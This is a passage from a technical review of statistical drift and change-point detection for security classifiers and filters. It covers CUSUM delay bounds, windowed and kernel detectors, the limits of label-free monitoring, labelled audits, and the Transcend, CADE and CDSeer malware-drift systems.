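Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each event after the shift adds KL(after‖before) nats on average, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches ln γ nats. This threshold limits false alarms. Every reset to zero starts a new attempt, and without a shift an attempt reaches a threshold h with probability at most e^(−h). A false alarm therefore takes at least e^h attempts on average, and each attempt uses at least one event, so a threshold of ln γ guarantees an ARL of at least γ.

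In the example, the divergence is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.005} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.995} = 0.00194 \text{ nats per event}$$

If γ is one million, ln γ is 13.8 and the formula gives a shortest possible mean delay of about 7,100 prompts. About 71 of those prompts would be flagged, compared with about 36 in the same number of normal prompts.

At this γ the formula is too pessimistic. In normal traffic 99.5% of attempts end with their first prompt, so a threshold of 13.8 gives far fewer false alarms than it guarantees. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, give a sharper approximation, whose main term is

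$$\mathrm{ARL} \approx \frac{e^h}{\zeta^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{after}\,\|\,\text{before})}$$

The factor ζ corrects for the sum overshooting the threshold and is about 0.80 in the example. The ARL at a threshold of 13.8 is then about 800 million prompts. A threshold of 7.1 is enough for an ARL of one million, and it cuts the mean delay to about 3,300 prompts. Since CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, 3,300 is the better estimate of the shortest possible delay. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, also prove an upper bound on the delay for any given threshold, which is about 8,400 prompts at 13.8.

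The table converts these delays into time for two services.

| Prompts per hour | Mean time between false alarms | γ (prompts) | Delay, Lorden's formula | Delay, sharper approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 1 million | 7.1 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 8.76 million | 8.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1 hour | 1 million | 26 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1 year | 8.76 billion | 42 seconds | 29 seconds |

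An ARL of one million prompts would give the large service a false alarm every hour. Operators should therefore choose the time between false alarms first and convert it into a number of events. A longer interval adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. The size of the shift affects the delay far more. If the flagged share rose to 0.6% instead of 1%, Lorden's formula would give a delay of 146,000 prompts, about 20 times as long, which is one reason for attackers to keep their changes small.

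Farran's monitor has a stricter guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%, however long it runs. In exchange, it requires more evidence as the stream gets older, and may need up to 31 nats for a shift that starts at the millionth event.

All these delays assume that the software can compute the true log-likelihood ratio. Itkin tested a case where it can't, which was detecting the token (a word or part of a word) at which a language model starts to make things up. With 33 measurements per token, the estimated divergence was 3.5 nats, and Lorden's formula gave a delay of 1.3 tokens at an ARL of 100. A trained recurrent network detected fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11–13 tokens to detect those. Its score captured less than a quarter of the available divergence, and recalibration could not recover the rest.

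### When the new distribution is unknown

Operators rarely know what an attack will look like, but a CUSUM rule designed for one shift also detects larger ones. If the flagged share jumps to 2%, the rule with a threshold of 7.1 raises an alarm after about 800 prompts. Smaller shifts are harder to detect. At a share of 0.7%, one prompt in 143 is flagged on average, but 138 unflagged prompts cancel out one flagged prompt, so the sum still falls slightly on average and keeps returning to zero. Detecting a fall in the share requires a second sum that runs in the opposite direction.

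The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) covers a whole family of shifts f_θ, where θ might be the new flagged share. For every possible starting point k, the software finds the θ that best fits the events since then, and it keeps the largest result:

$$G_n = \max_{k \le n}\;\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=k}^{n}\ln\frac{f_\theta(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

The work per event grows without limit, because each new event requires rechecking all earlier starting points. Software usually restricts the search to the last w events. According to Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, this window must be at least as long as the detection delay, so in the example it would hold several thousand prompts. They propose estimating θ from the previous w events and using it in the ordinary CUSUM update, which then needs only one addition per event. They prove that much shorter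 windows are enough as γ becomes very large. This helps little with rare events, since at a share of 1%, a window of 100 prompts contains on average one flagged prompt, too few to estimate θ.

Flynn and Yoo's kernel CUSUM doesn't assume a family of distributions. It compares pairs of new events with pairs from the reference data using MMD, subtracts a constant δ and adds the result to the running sum. It can detect any shift whose squared MMD from the reference exceeds δ. In one simulated run, the variance of normally distributed data rose from 1 to 4 at event 200. Ordinary CUSUM, which was given both distributions, raised an alarm at event 212 and the kernel version at event 225, but Flynn and Yoo had not set the two thresholds to give the same false alarm rate. In *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2023) present another variant that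 uses gradients of the log densities, for models whose probabilities take too much computation to normalise.

### Fixed and adaptive windows

Many monitors compare the latest window with the reference, so the operator must choose the window's length. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the usual trade-off: large windows can miss rapid drift, and small ones can miss gradual drift. The table shows this trade-off for the same filter. Each limit gives a mean of roughly 1.5 million prompts between false alarms. The window figures assume the shift starts at the beginning of a window.

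| Rule | Alarm limit | Mean delay, rise to 1% | Mean delay, rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of 1,000 prompts | 14 flagged | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| Windows of 4,000 | 34 flagged | 4,700 | 4,000 |
| Windows of 20,000 | 123 flagged | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| CUSUM designed for 1% | Sum of 7.5 | 3,500 | 260 |

The shortest window detects the larger rise soonest but usually needs several tests to detect the smaller one. CUSUM does better in both columns, partly because, in the first column, it is designed for the exact shift that occurs.

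Slow drift can go undetected if the software compares each window with the one before it. A share that rises from 0.5% to 1% over 50 windows moves by only 0.01 percentage points at each step, too little to raise an alarm. Comparing each window with a fixed reference window avoids this because the difference accumulates.

ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduce in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, adjusts its window length to the data. It keeps recent values in one window and tests ways of splitting them into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would allow, it drops the oldest values. The window grows while the stream is stable and shrinks after an abrupt change. During gradual drift, the window can keep growing until the difference becomes detectable.

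Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on ADWIN's false positives and false negatives. Farran objects that the limit on false positives applies to a single window, so false positives still accumulate as the stream gets longer. Once ADWIN has dropped the old values, it treats the new level as normal, so an operator who wants to know how far traffic has moved since release still needs a fixed reference.

### Dependent events and daily cycles

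The run lengths above assume independent events. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this assumption is hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and tools feed results back into the conversation. Suppose users retry blocked prompts, so that flagged prompts arrive in bursts of five while their overall share stays at 0.5%. Each burst adds almost 3.5 to the sum, and three bursts close together exceed the threshold of 7.1. False alarms then occur about every 9,000 prompts instead of every million.

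Counting each burst as one event removes most of this effect. Xie, Zou and colleagues describe a more general CUSUM that replaces each probability with its conditional value given all earlier events, but this version requires a model of how events depend on earlier ones. Operators can also set the threshold by replaying quiet traffic through the monitor, as long as they keep the original order, because shuffling would break up the bursts.

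Two studies of forecasting streams show that a formal guarantee on false alarms can fail badly when observations are dependent. Both tested e-detectors, sequential tests that guarantee an average run length without a model of the new distribution. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) found alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold, and its successor, *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), extended the test to 405 runs and found alarms in all of them. At a threshold meant to give at least 10,000 steps before the first false alarm, one detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run over 135 of the runs. One alarm per 10,000 steps would have given between one and five. The guarantee does not cover repeated alarms after restarts, and some alarms may have reflected real changes, but the gap is too wide for operators to rely on the nominal rate. The earlier paper recommends that any such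 guarantee be reported with alarm counts on clean data and checks for dependence.

Daily cycles can also look like drift. Suppose the small service's filter flags 0.3% of prompts for 16 hours and 0.9% for the other eight, which averages 0.5% if traffic is even. During those eight hours the CUSUM climbs by about 10, enough for a false alarm almost every day. Using a different value of f₀ for each hour of the day, or of the week if weekends differ, corrects for this. A weekly cycle has 168 hours, so each hourly reference contains far less data and takes several weeks to build.

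### Many features at once

Testing thousands of features separately increases false alarms further. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of features. It keeps the chance of any false alarm in a window at or below the original level, even when features are correlated. In the summary, Singh credits the correction with a large reduction in false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it for every detector and batch size, so the experiment doesn't support that conclusion.

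The equivalent for CUSUM is to run one sum per feature and multiply γ by the number of features. This raises the threshold by only the logarithm of that number, which is 8.4 nats for the 4,561 Android features of Haque and colleagues. If one of those features shifted as the flagged share does in the example, Lorden's formula would give a detection delay of about 11,400 events instead of 7,100.

Separate tests can still miss a small shift spread over many features. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 independent features whose means all moved by 0.03 standard deviations. With 5,000 inputs in each sample, the shift in each feature is about 1.5 standard errors, below the Bonferroni limit of about 3.5. Summing all 100 features, with signs matched to the direction of each shift, gives a combined shift of 15 standard errors.

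Tan and colleagues test all features together by splitting the training data, the reference window and the current window into batches. They measure the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a current batch, then apply a paired t-test to the differences between the two distances. This takes much less computation than repeatedly shuffling the full windows. However, the t-test assumes independent batches, so bursts that span several batches can also cause false alarms.

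## When does a measured shift mean the classifier has got worse?

A drift alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the classifier may be as accurate as before. Let P be the current distribution of inputs and labels, and Q the reference. The divergence between them has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{XY}\,\|\,Q_{XY}) = \mathrm{KL}(P_X\,\|\,Q_X) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_{Y|x}\,\|\,Q_{Y|x})\right]$$

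The chain rule splits the KL divergence between two joint distributions, P and Q, into an input term and a label term. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (2022) shows that this follows from writing each joint probability as the probability of the input times the probability of the label given the input, which turns the log ratio into a sum. The input term, KL(P_X‖Q_X), measures input shift, and the label term, the expectation over P_X of KL(P_{Y|X}‖Q_{Y|X}), measures concept drift. A monitor without labels can estimate only the input term.

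Suppose 1% of apps both use Android's accessibility service and draw over other apps, and the classifier passes them all as benign. The share of these apps that are malware then rises from 2% to 60%. If the mix of apps stays the same, the input term is zero and the label term is 0.017 nats. Missed malware of this kind has risen from 0.02% to 0.6% of all apps, but every histogram of features or scores is unchanged.

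Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, confirmed this blind spot on 1,370,742 Lending Club loans. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on loans from 2008 to predict defaults, then compared each year from 2009 to 2018 with 2008 using four measures that need no labels: the PSI of the features, the PSI of the scores, the entropy of the predictions and a KS distance between confidence distributions. Solozobov then flipped the labels of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013, and left the features alone. The flips did not change any of the four measures in any of the ten years. If the flips are random, flipping 25% of labels would reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 65%.

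The zeros were inevitable because the measures never use the labels. The experiment checks the argument and the software, but it can't show how often real concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) notes that such drift may or may not appear in the input distribution, P(X).

Comparing two models can't reveal pure concept drift either if both stay fixed. In *STUDD*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021) train a student model to imitate the deployed classifier and treat growing disagreement between the two as a sign of drift. They hypothesise that concept drift will disturb the imitation, but both models' predictions depend only on the inputs, so pure concept drift can't affect them. Solozobov suggests using disagreement between models to catch attacks that imitate normal inputs, which has the same weakness unless one of the models has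 learned from newer labels.

### How much the error can change

The joint divergence does limit the change in the error rate. A classifier's error is the probability of a particular set of input-label pairs, namely those it gets wrong. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, so the error can't change by more than that. Pinsker's inequality then limits the TV:

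$$|\text{error}_P - \text{error}_Q| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P_{XY}, Q_{XY}) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{XY}\,\|\,Q_{XY})}$$

*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for any loss between zero and M, the expected loss can increase by at most M times the square root of half the KL divergence.

The KL bound on the rise in error is loose. The worked example with four score bins had a divergence of 0.047 nats. If that were the whole joint divergence, the error could rise by up to 15 percentage points, or not at all. The total variation (TV) distance between the two histograms is only 10 points, so the other 5 come from slack in Pinsker's inequality. In the accessibility example, the error rises by 0.58 points, which equals the TV distance, but the KL bound allows a rise of 9.2 points.

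To guarantee that the error rate changes by at most one percentage point, the joint divergence would have to be below 0.0002 nats. That limit is still too loose for rare attacks. If attacks make up 0.1% of inputs, a perfect classifier could start missing all of them and its error rate would rise by only 0.1 points. Ruling this out requires a divergence below 0.000002 nats. With four bins and a known reference, sampling noise alone produces an average divergence of that size in a window of 750,000 inputs.

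An operator with unlabelled data can't apply the bound, because the label term is unknown. For a malware family with features absent from the reference, the old label probabilities are undefined. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) identifies this as a flaw in an earlier bound that measures input shift and concept drift separately.

### What histograms, scores and embeddings lose

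Monitors usually reduce each input x to something smaller, z, such as a bin, a score or an embedding. If they use the same function in both windows, the divergence of z can't exceed that of x. This is the data-processing inequality, and it follows from the chain rule for the pair (X, Z):

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_X\,\|\,Q_X) = \mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_Z}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_{X|z}\,\|\,Q_{X|z})\right]$$

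The left side needs no extra term for Z, because z depends on x in the same way in both windows. The expectation on the right is the divergence among inputs that share the same z. The monitor discards this term, which is never negative. In the worked example, merging the two highest score bins reduces the divergence from 0.047 to 0.035 nats.

If the divergence between score distributions is too large to be explained by sampling noise, the inputs have shifted, but a small divergence doesn't rule out a shift. Scores don't reflect features the classifier doesn't use, and those features may be what distinguishes a new attack. Compressing the inputs can still make estimates more reliable, as it did for Leong's density ratios.

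Compression can also make input shift look like concept drift. Suppose a low score band contains harmless apps and a few trojans, and then trojans become more common. Each app's correct label stays the same, but the share of malware in that band rises. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, compression can't increase the label term if the representation keeps all the information about the label. Training can encourage the representation to keep that information for old data, but not for attacks that appear later.

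### Harmless shifts and hidden attacks

If a new programming interface spreads from 5% to 40% of apps, the divergence for that feature is 0.56 nats, twelve times that of the worked example. If the classifier ignores the feature and nothing else changes, its accuracy stays the same.

Suppose a new attack makes up 0.1% of inputs and always lands in the lowest of the four score bins. That bin grows from 70% to 70.03%, and the divergence is 0.0000002 nats. A window would need about 18 million inputs for the shift to reach the 5% chi-square limit. If older attacks also make up 0.1% of inputs and the classifier catches 95% of them, the false negative rate rises from 5% to 53%.

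Measured shifts also fail to track accuracy in real data. Kamol and colleagues averaged the Jeffreys divergence, the same sum as PSI, across features. The static features of malware stayed fairly stable, yet the F1 of models trained on those features in 2013 apps fell from about 90% on 2014 apps to 28–36% on apps from 2018–2025. Function-call graphs drifted much more, but XGBoost, a decision-tree model, lost 65 points with graph features and 60 with static ones, so the extra drift had little effect on the loss. Averaging over 2,390 static features may have hidden large changes in the few that mattered.

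Other fields have the same problem. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports that precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. Solozobov cites the opposite case, a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in operation. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), practitioners still use feature drift as a stand-in for lost accuracy, even though the two are weakly correlated.

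### Labelled audit samples

Analysts can measure accuracy directly by labelling a sample of recent inputs, and a larger sample lets them detect smaller declines. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) calls a shift harmful only if accuracy on 1,280 labelled inputs drops by more than about 4.8 points. This threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is cautious because it holds at any error rate. At an error rate of 1%, accuracy measured on 1,280 inputs has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so analysts can detect much smaller declines.

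Audits need more labels when attacks are rare. If 0.1% of the inputs that a classifier passes are attacks, 61% of random 500-input audits will contain none. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 3,000 labels.

Importance sampling reduces the labelling needed by choosing likely errors more often and giving them less weight. If an input is ten times as likely to be sampled as it would be at random, it gets a tenth of the weight. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) first divides the inputs into groups, for instance by predicted class, and allocates labels to each group in proportion to its size. Within each group, it favours inputs with a high value of some proxy for error, such as the classifier's uncertainty.

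On a proprietary classifier with an error rate of 0.44%, importance sampling with groups was 6.3 times as efficient as random sampling. With 500 labels, it reduced the standard error from about 0.30 to 0.12 percentage points, a precision that would have taken about 3,200 randomly sampled labels. Importance sampling without groups was 4.2 times as efficient as random sampling. The gain depends on the proxy, and on a small breast-cancer dataset plain importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling. If the proxy is the classifier's uncertainty, the sample will rarely include an attack that the classifier confidently calls harmless, and when it does, the attack's large weight makes the estimate jump. Security teams should therefore reserve part of each audit for purely random inputs.

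Audits also detect a decline late if their labels arrive late. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a detector that tracked precision raised an alarm soon after the decline began when labels arrived immediately. With a week's delay, the alarm came several steps late, and with delays of months to years, the detector never raised one during the simulation.

### Estimating accuracy with few labels or none

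Some methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's own confidence. If its probabilities are calibrated, so that nine in ten inputs with a malware probability of 90% are malware, its error rate equals the average probability it assigns to its decisions being wrong. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites evidence that such estimates can outperform those based on the size of a shift, but also that uncertainty estimates can become unreliable under shift. If the classifier gives a new attack a malware probability of 1%, each missed attack adds only 0.01 to the estimated number of errors, instead of 1.

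Another method reweights old labelled inputs to match the current mix. It assumes that the correct label for each input is unchanged and that the old data includes every kind of current input, but either assumption can fail when attackers adapt.

A few true labels can correct these estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to predict labels for many unlabelled inputs. The method calculates the deployed model's error against those predictions, then adds a correction from audited inputs, whose true labels are known. If the error against the predicted labels is 4%, but on the audited inputs the error against the true labels is two points higher than the error against the predicted ones, the estimate is 6%. The estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, as long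 as the audited inputs are a random sample.

In an image-recognition test with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, the true error crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor with only the labelled inputs raised one at about step 800. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm. In a test on a question-answering language model, the error crossed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530, so in both tests the combined monitor was only modestly faster. Part of the delay comes from monitoring the average error since release. If the error is 1% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 5%, the average takes another 333 steps to reach 2%.

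### Monitoring classes and segments separately

A security classifier's overall accuracy can improve while it gets worse at detecting malware. In the Android results of Haque and colleagues, the detector missed far more malware in later years but flagged fewer benign apps. If malware made up 1% of apps, those changes would lower the overall error from 2.7% to 1.9%. Audits should therefore report false negatives and false positives separately.

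Monitoring by segment, such as file type or language, also makes small attacks easier to find, even without labels. If the new attack that makes up 0.1% of inputs occurs only in a file type that accounts for 2% of them, it makes up 5% of that segment. If scores in the segment normally follow the same histogram as elsewhere, about 7,300 files of that type are enough to reach the chi-square limit. Collecting that many takes 365,000 inputs overall, instead of 18 million without segments. Testing 50 segments at once roughly doubles the limit, but the number of inputs needed is still far below 18 million. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for toxicity moderation, monitors harmful content and high-risk segments separately, in addition to all traffic.

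### CDSeer

*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CDSeer, a method developed with the telecoms company Ericsson that uses a few labels to detect concept drift directly. CDSeer runs a second model, the inspector, alongside the deployed classifier. It groups the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters, and an expert labels one input from each, at most about 1% of the data. CDSeer keeps the 15 newest labels, spreads them to nearby unlabelled inputs and retrains the inspector on all these labelled inputs. When the correct labels change, the inspector learns the new ones and its predictions begin to differ from the classifier's. A Page-Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, raises an alarm when these differences increase.

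Pham and colleagues tested it on three datasets, each with two concept drifts and no input shift. They compared it with ECHO, which also requests selected labels, and with a Page-Hinkley test on the classifier's true errors. In the table, precision and recall refer to drift alarms, not individual inputs.

| Data | Detector | Precision | Recall | Inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router congestion | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
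| | ECHO | 14% | 100% | 48% |
| | CDSeer | 71% | 100% | 0.6% |
| SEA (synthetic) | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | ECHO | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| | CDSeer | 62% | 80% | 0.6% |
| Sine (synthetic) | Page-Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| | ECHO | 100% | 50% | 0.03% |
| | CDSeer | 48% | 80% | 0.6% |

CDSeer found most of the drifts, which a label-free monitor could not have done, but about half its alarms on Sine were false. Each dataset has only two drifts, so the recall figures are rough. One of the Sine drifts reverses every label, a change much easier to detect than a new attack. On the router data, retraining after CDSeer's alarms raised accuracy only from 96.6% to 96.8%, compared with 97.9% for the fully labelled test.

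The method is poorly suited to rare attacks because its usual clustering algorithm needs at least ten similar inputs in a window of 1,000 to form a cluster. An attack that makes up 0.1% of traffic contributes about one input per window, so the expert would probably never see it.

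## Which other drift detectors do security systems use?

A KL monitor computes one score for a whole window of inputs. After an alarm, analysts know that something has changed, and perhaps in which score bin, but not which files to open. Other detectors score each input separately by how poorly it fits the training data. Analysts can then inspect the worst fits first, as time allows, and the system can leave the worst ones unclassified. A good per-sample detector ranks samples from a new malware family first, even if the family is too rare to change the window's histogram noticeably.

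### Transcend and Transcendent

Transcend, a 2017 system, uses statistics from conformal prediction, which compares each new input with known examples of a class. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) analyse why Transcend works and present a faster version, Transcendent.

Both systems need a nonconformity measure, a number that grows as an input looks less like the known examples of a class. With a random forest, it can be the share of trees that disagree with the forest's verdict. With a linear classifier, it can be the negated distance from the decision boundary, so that inputs near the boundary count as poor examples of their class. If the class has N known examples with nonconformity values α_i, the p-value of a new input is the share of them that fit the class no better than it does:

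$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}\}}{N}$$

Suppose the classifier labels a new app benign at a distance of 0.3 from the boundary. Ten known benign apps lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3. Only one of them is at least as close to the boundary as the new app, so the new app's p-value for the benign class is 0.1. This is its credibility, the p-value for the predicted class. Suppose also that one of ten known malware samples lies at least 0.3 from the boundary on the benign side, so the app's p-value for malware is also 0.1. Both p-values are low, so the app fits neither class well. Confidence is one minus the highest p-value among the other classes, here 0.9. If the credibility threshold for benign verdicts is 0.15, the system rejects the verdict and quarantines the app for an analyst.

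Without drift, credibilities spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.15 quarantines about 15% of apps. Transcendent tries random combinations of thresholds, one per class, discards those that reject 15% or more of the calibration examples, and keeps the combination with the highest F1 on the accepted examples.

The p-value is only as reliable as the nonconformity measure. If an unfamiliar trojan falls on the benign side, five units from the boundary, all ten benign apps are closer to the boundary than it is, so its credibility is 1.

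The original Transcend retrains the classifier once for each training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimate would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Transcendent can instead calibrate on a held-out part of the training data, which took 11.5 hours. A more thorough version, which took about 36 hours, trains ten models, calibrates each on a different tenth of the data and decides by majority vote.

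Barbero and colleagues trained the linear classifier DREBIN on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 to 2018. The ten-model version of the rejection method raised the area under time for F1 from 0.48 without rejection to 0.95 on the apps it accepted. The single-split version raised it from 0.44 to 0.76. When they set thresholds on the classifier's output probabilities instead, the accepted apps scored only 0.53 and 0.39.

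These results are several years old, and two of the conclusions drawn from them are too strong. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the classifier would have got every rejected app wrong, because the rejected apps had an F1 of zero under the single-split version. But F1 ignores benign apps that the classifier correctly clears, so a score of zero shows only that the system rejected no correct detections of malware. The system rejected about 26 apps a day, and the collection contains only about 14 malware samples a day, so at least about 12 of the rejected apps must have been benign, and the classifier may have cleared those correctly.

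Credibility's advantage over output probabilities also comes partly from the choice of thresholds. Credibility again did better in a test on Windows files from 2017, although the nonconformity measure was the output probability itself. With that measure, the two scores rank files in the same order within each predicted class, so the difference must come from where the thresholds fall. A random search finds good thresholds more easily for credibilities, which spread evenly between 0 and 1, than for probabilities that cluster near 0 and 1.

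The evaluation was still much more realistic than that of the original Transcend, which simulated drift by joining two Android collections, Drebin and Marvin. Barbero and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 697 between the training and test malware in that experiment, compared with an average of 190 in their own data, so the shift in the original test was much larger and easier to detect.

### CADE

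Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, object that distances between raw feature vectors mean little when there are thousands of features. Their system learns its own distance. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a contrastive term for pairs of inputs:

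$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\left[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\right]$$

Here d_ij is the distance between the compressed versions of inputs i and j, and y_ij is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 otherwise. The contrastive term pulls inputs of the same class together and separates those of different classes until they are at least m apart. The weight λ balances the two terms.

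CADE then averages the compressed training inputs of each class to find the class centre. For a new input at distance d_i from the centre of class i, it calculates

$$A = \min_i \frac{|d_i-\tilde{d}_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}$$

where d̃_i is the median distance of the class's training inputs from their centre, and MAD_i is a constant times the median deviation from d̃_i. A score above 3.5 marks the input as drifting. If a class has a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, a file at distance 2.0 scores 5 and gets flagged. In a looser class with a MAD of 0.5, the same file scores 2 and passes. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a file at distance 0.2 in the tight class scores 4 and also gets flagged, although it is closer to the centre than most members. The list for analysts avoids this oddity by ranking flagged files by their distance from the nearest centre.

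CADE explains why a sample drifted by looking for a small set of features that would move it closer to the nearest class if they took the values of a typical member. For FakeDoc, an Android malware family that signs victims up for paid text messages, it selected about 45 of 1,340 features on average, and replacing their values moved 98% of the samples inside the class limit. In one sample, many of the selected features were permissions and function calls for reading and sending text messages. The method did less well on a network attack called Infiltration, where replacing about 16 features shortened the distance to the class by 80% but brought only 1.4% of samples inside the limit.

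Yang and colleagues tested detection by removing one or more families from the training data and measuring how well each method found those families among later inputs. The Drebin dataset held 3,317 samples from eight Android malware families, taken from a collection that covers 2010 to 2012. The IDS2018 dataset held benign traffic and three kinds of attack. The third dataset came from a security company and covered Windows malware from August 2019 to February 2020, with 15 families in training and 155 new ones in the test.

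| Data | CADE, F1 | Transcend, F1 | Plain autoencoder, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| IDS2018 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Company malware | 0.87 | 0.76 | not given |

For Drebin and IDS2018, each F1 is the highest an analyst could reach by choosing where to stop in the ranked list, but nobody would know the best stopping point in practice. Most of CADE's false alarms on the company data were unusual variants of known families, which an analyst might want to see anyway.

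CADE also chose better examples for retraining than Transcend did. A malware classifier trained on Drebin had an F1 of 0.70 on Marvin. Adding 100 labelled samples selected by CADE raised this to 0.91, while adding 100 selected by Transcend raised it only to 0.71. However, Barbero and colleagues had criticised the shift between these two datasets as unnaturally large.

A detector with its own model of the data can also flag changes that don't affect the classifier. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) criticises CADE because its autoencoder learns separately from the classifier and may miss the patterns the classifier depends on.

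### Do unusual inputs contain the errors?

Finding a new malware family differs from finding the classifier's mistakes. The classifier may easily recognise a new family as malware, and it may label a trojan benign with high confidence because the trojan looks like an ordinary app. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested whether drift scores rank the classifier's mistakes highest. They compared ten Android classifiers, including one with CADE, and four versions of Transcendent. The classifiers trained on apps from 2021 and then received new labels every month. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024.

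The main measure in this comparison is an average of error rates. The first rate covers only the most confident prediction, and each later rate also includes the next most confident one. With five predictions and one error, the average is 0.04 if the error comes last and 0.46 if it comes first. Subtracting the best possible value, 0.04, leaves the excess due to poor ranking. Confident errors raise the measure most, which is appropriate because analysts would not otherwise see them.

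CADE's errors clustered at low drift scores, although its design relies on errors having high ones. The misclassified apps lay at ordinary distances from a class centre, so CADE would not have sent them to an analyst. The difference from CADE's original results is plausible because this test used only two broad classes, benign and malware, and new malware can easily fall near the centre of the benign class.

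Herzog and colleagues also let each system withhold its most uncertain verdicts. Each month, they set the threshold that would have withheld an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. For most classifiers, F1 was lower on the accepted apps than on all apps. All four versions of Transcendent and one other method gained from withholding at each of the four monthly labelling budgets, which ranged from 50 to 400 apps.

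Withholding uncertain verdicts can lower F1. Suppose a month brings 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, and the classifier catches 70, misses 30 and raises 20 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.74. If a system withholds the verdicts on 100 apps that the classifier called benign, 20 of which are missed malware, F1 rises to 0.82. If it instead withholds 40 correct detections, 10 false alarms, 10 missed malware samples and 40 correctly cleared apps, it also removes 20 errors, but F1 falls to 0.67. Transcendent may have gained because it mostly withheld benign verdicts, which would match the F1 of zero among rejected apps in its original evaluation.

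The comparison with plain classifier uncertainty therefore favours Transcendent, but it isn't a clean one, because the versions of Transcendent chose their own apps for labelling and so also learned from different data. The monthly F1 of every method, including Transcendent, still fell over the 30 months, at every budget and in every repetition. On three older Android datasets, the methods that Herzog and colleagues retested ranked in broadly the same order, but F1 declined only mildly on one dataset and not at all on the other two.

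Thresholds from earlier months can also fail abruptly. One variant used CADE to choose apps for labelling and the classifier's own uncertainty to withhold verdicts. In 31 of 150 monthly tests (30 months, five repetitions), it accepted fewer than 20 apps. At least 1,700 apps arrived each month, so almost all of them would have gone into quarantine in those tests. Capping the number of apps sent for review avoids this overload, but the remaining apps then keep their uncertain verdicts.

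### OWAD and shifts in normal behaviour

Some intrusion detectors learn only from normal activity and raise an alarm when something deviates from it. They don't need examples of attacks, but an ordinary software update can change normal activity and cause thousands of false alarms. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, which uses KL divergence to detect such changes and then selects samples for analysts to label.

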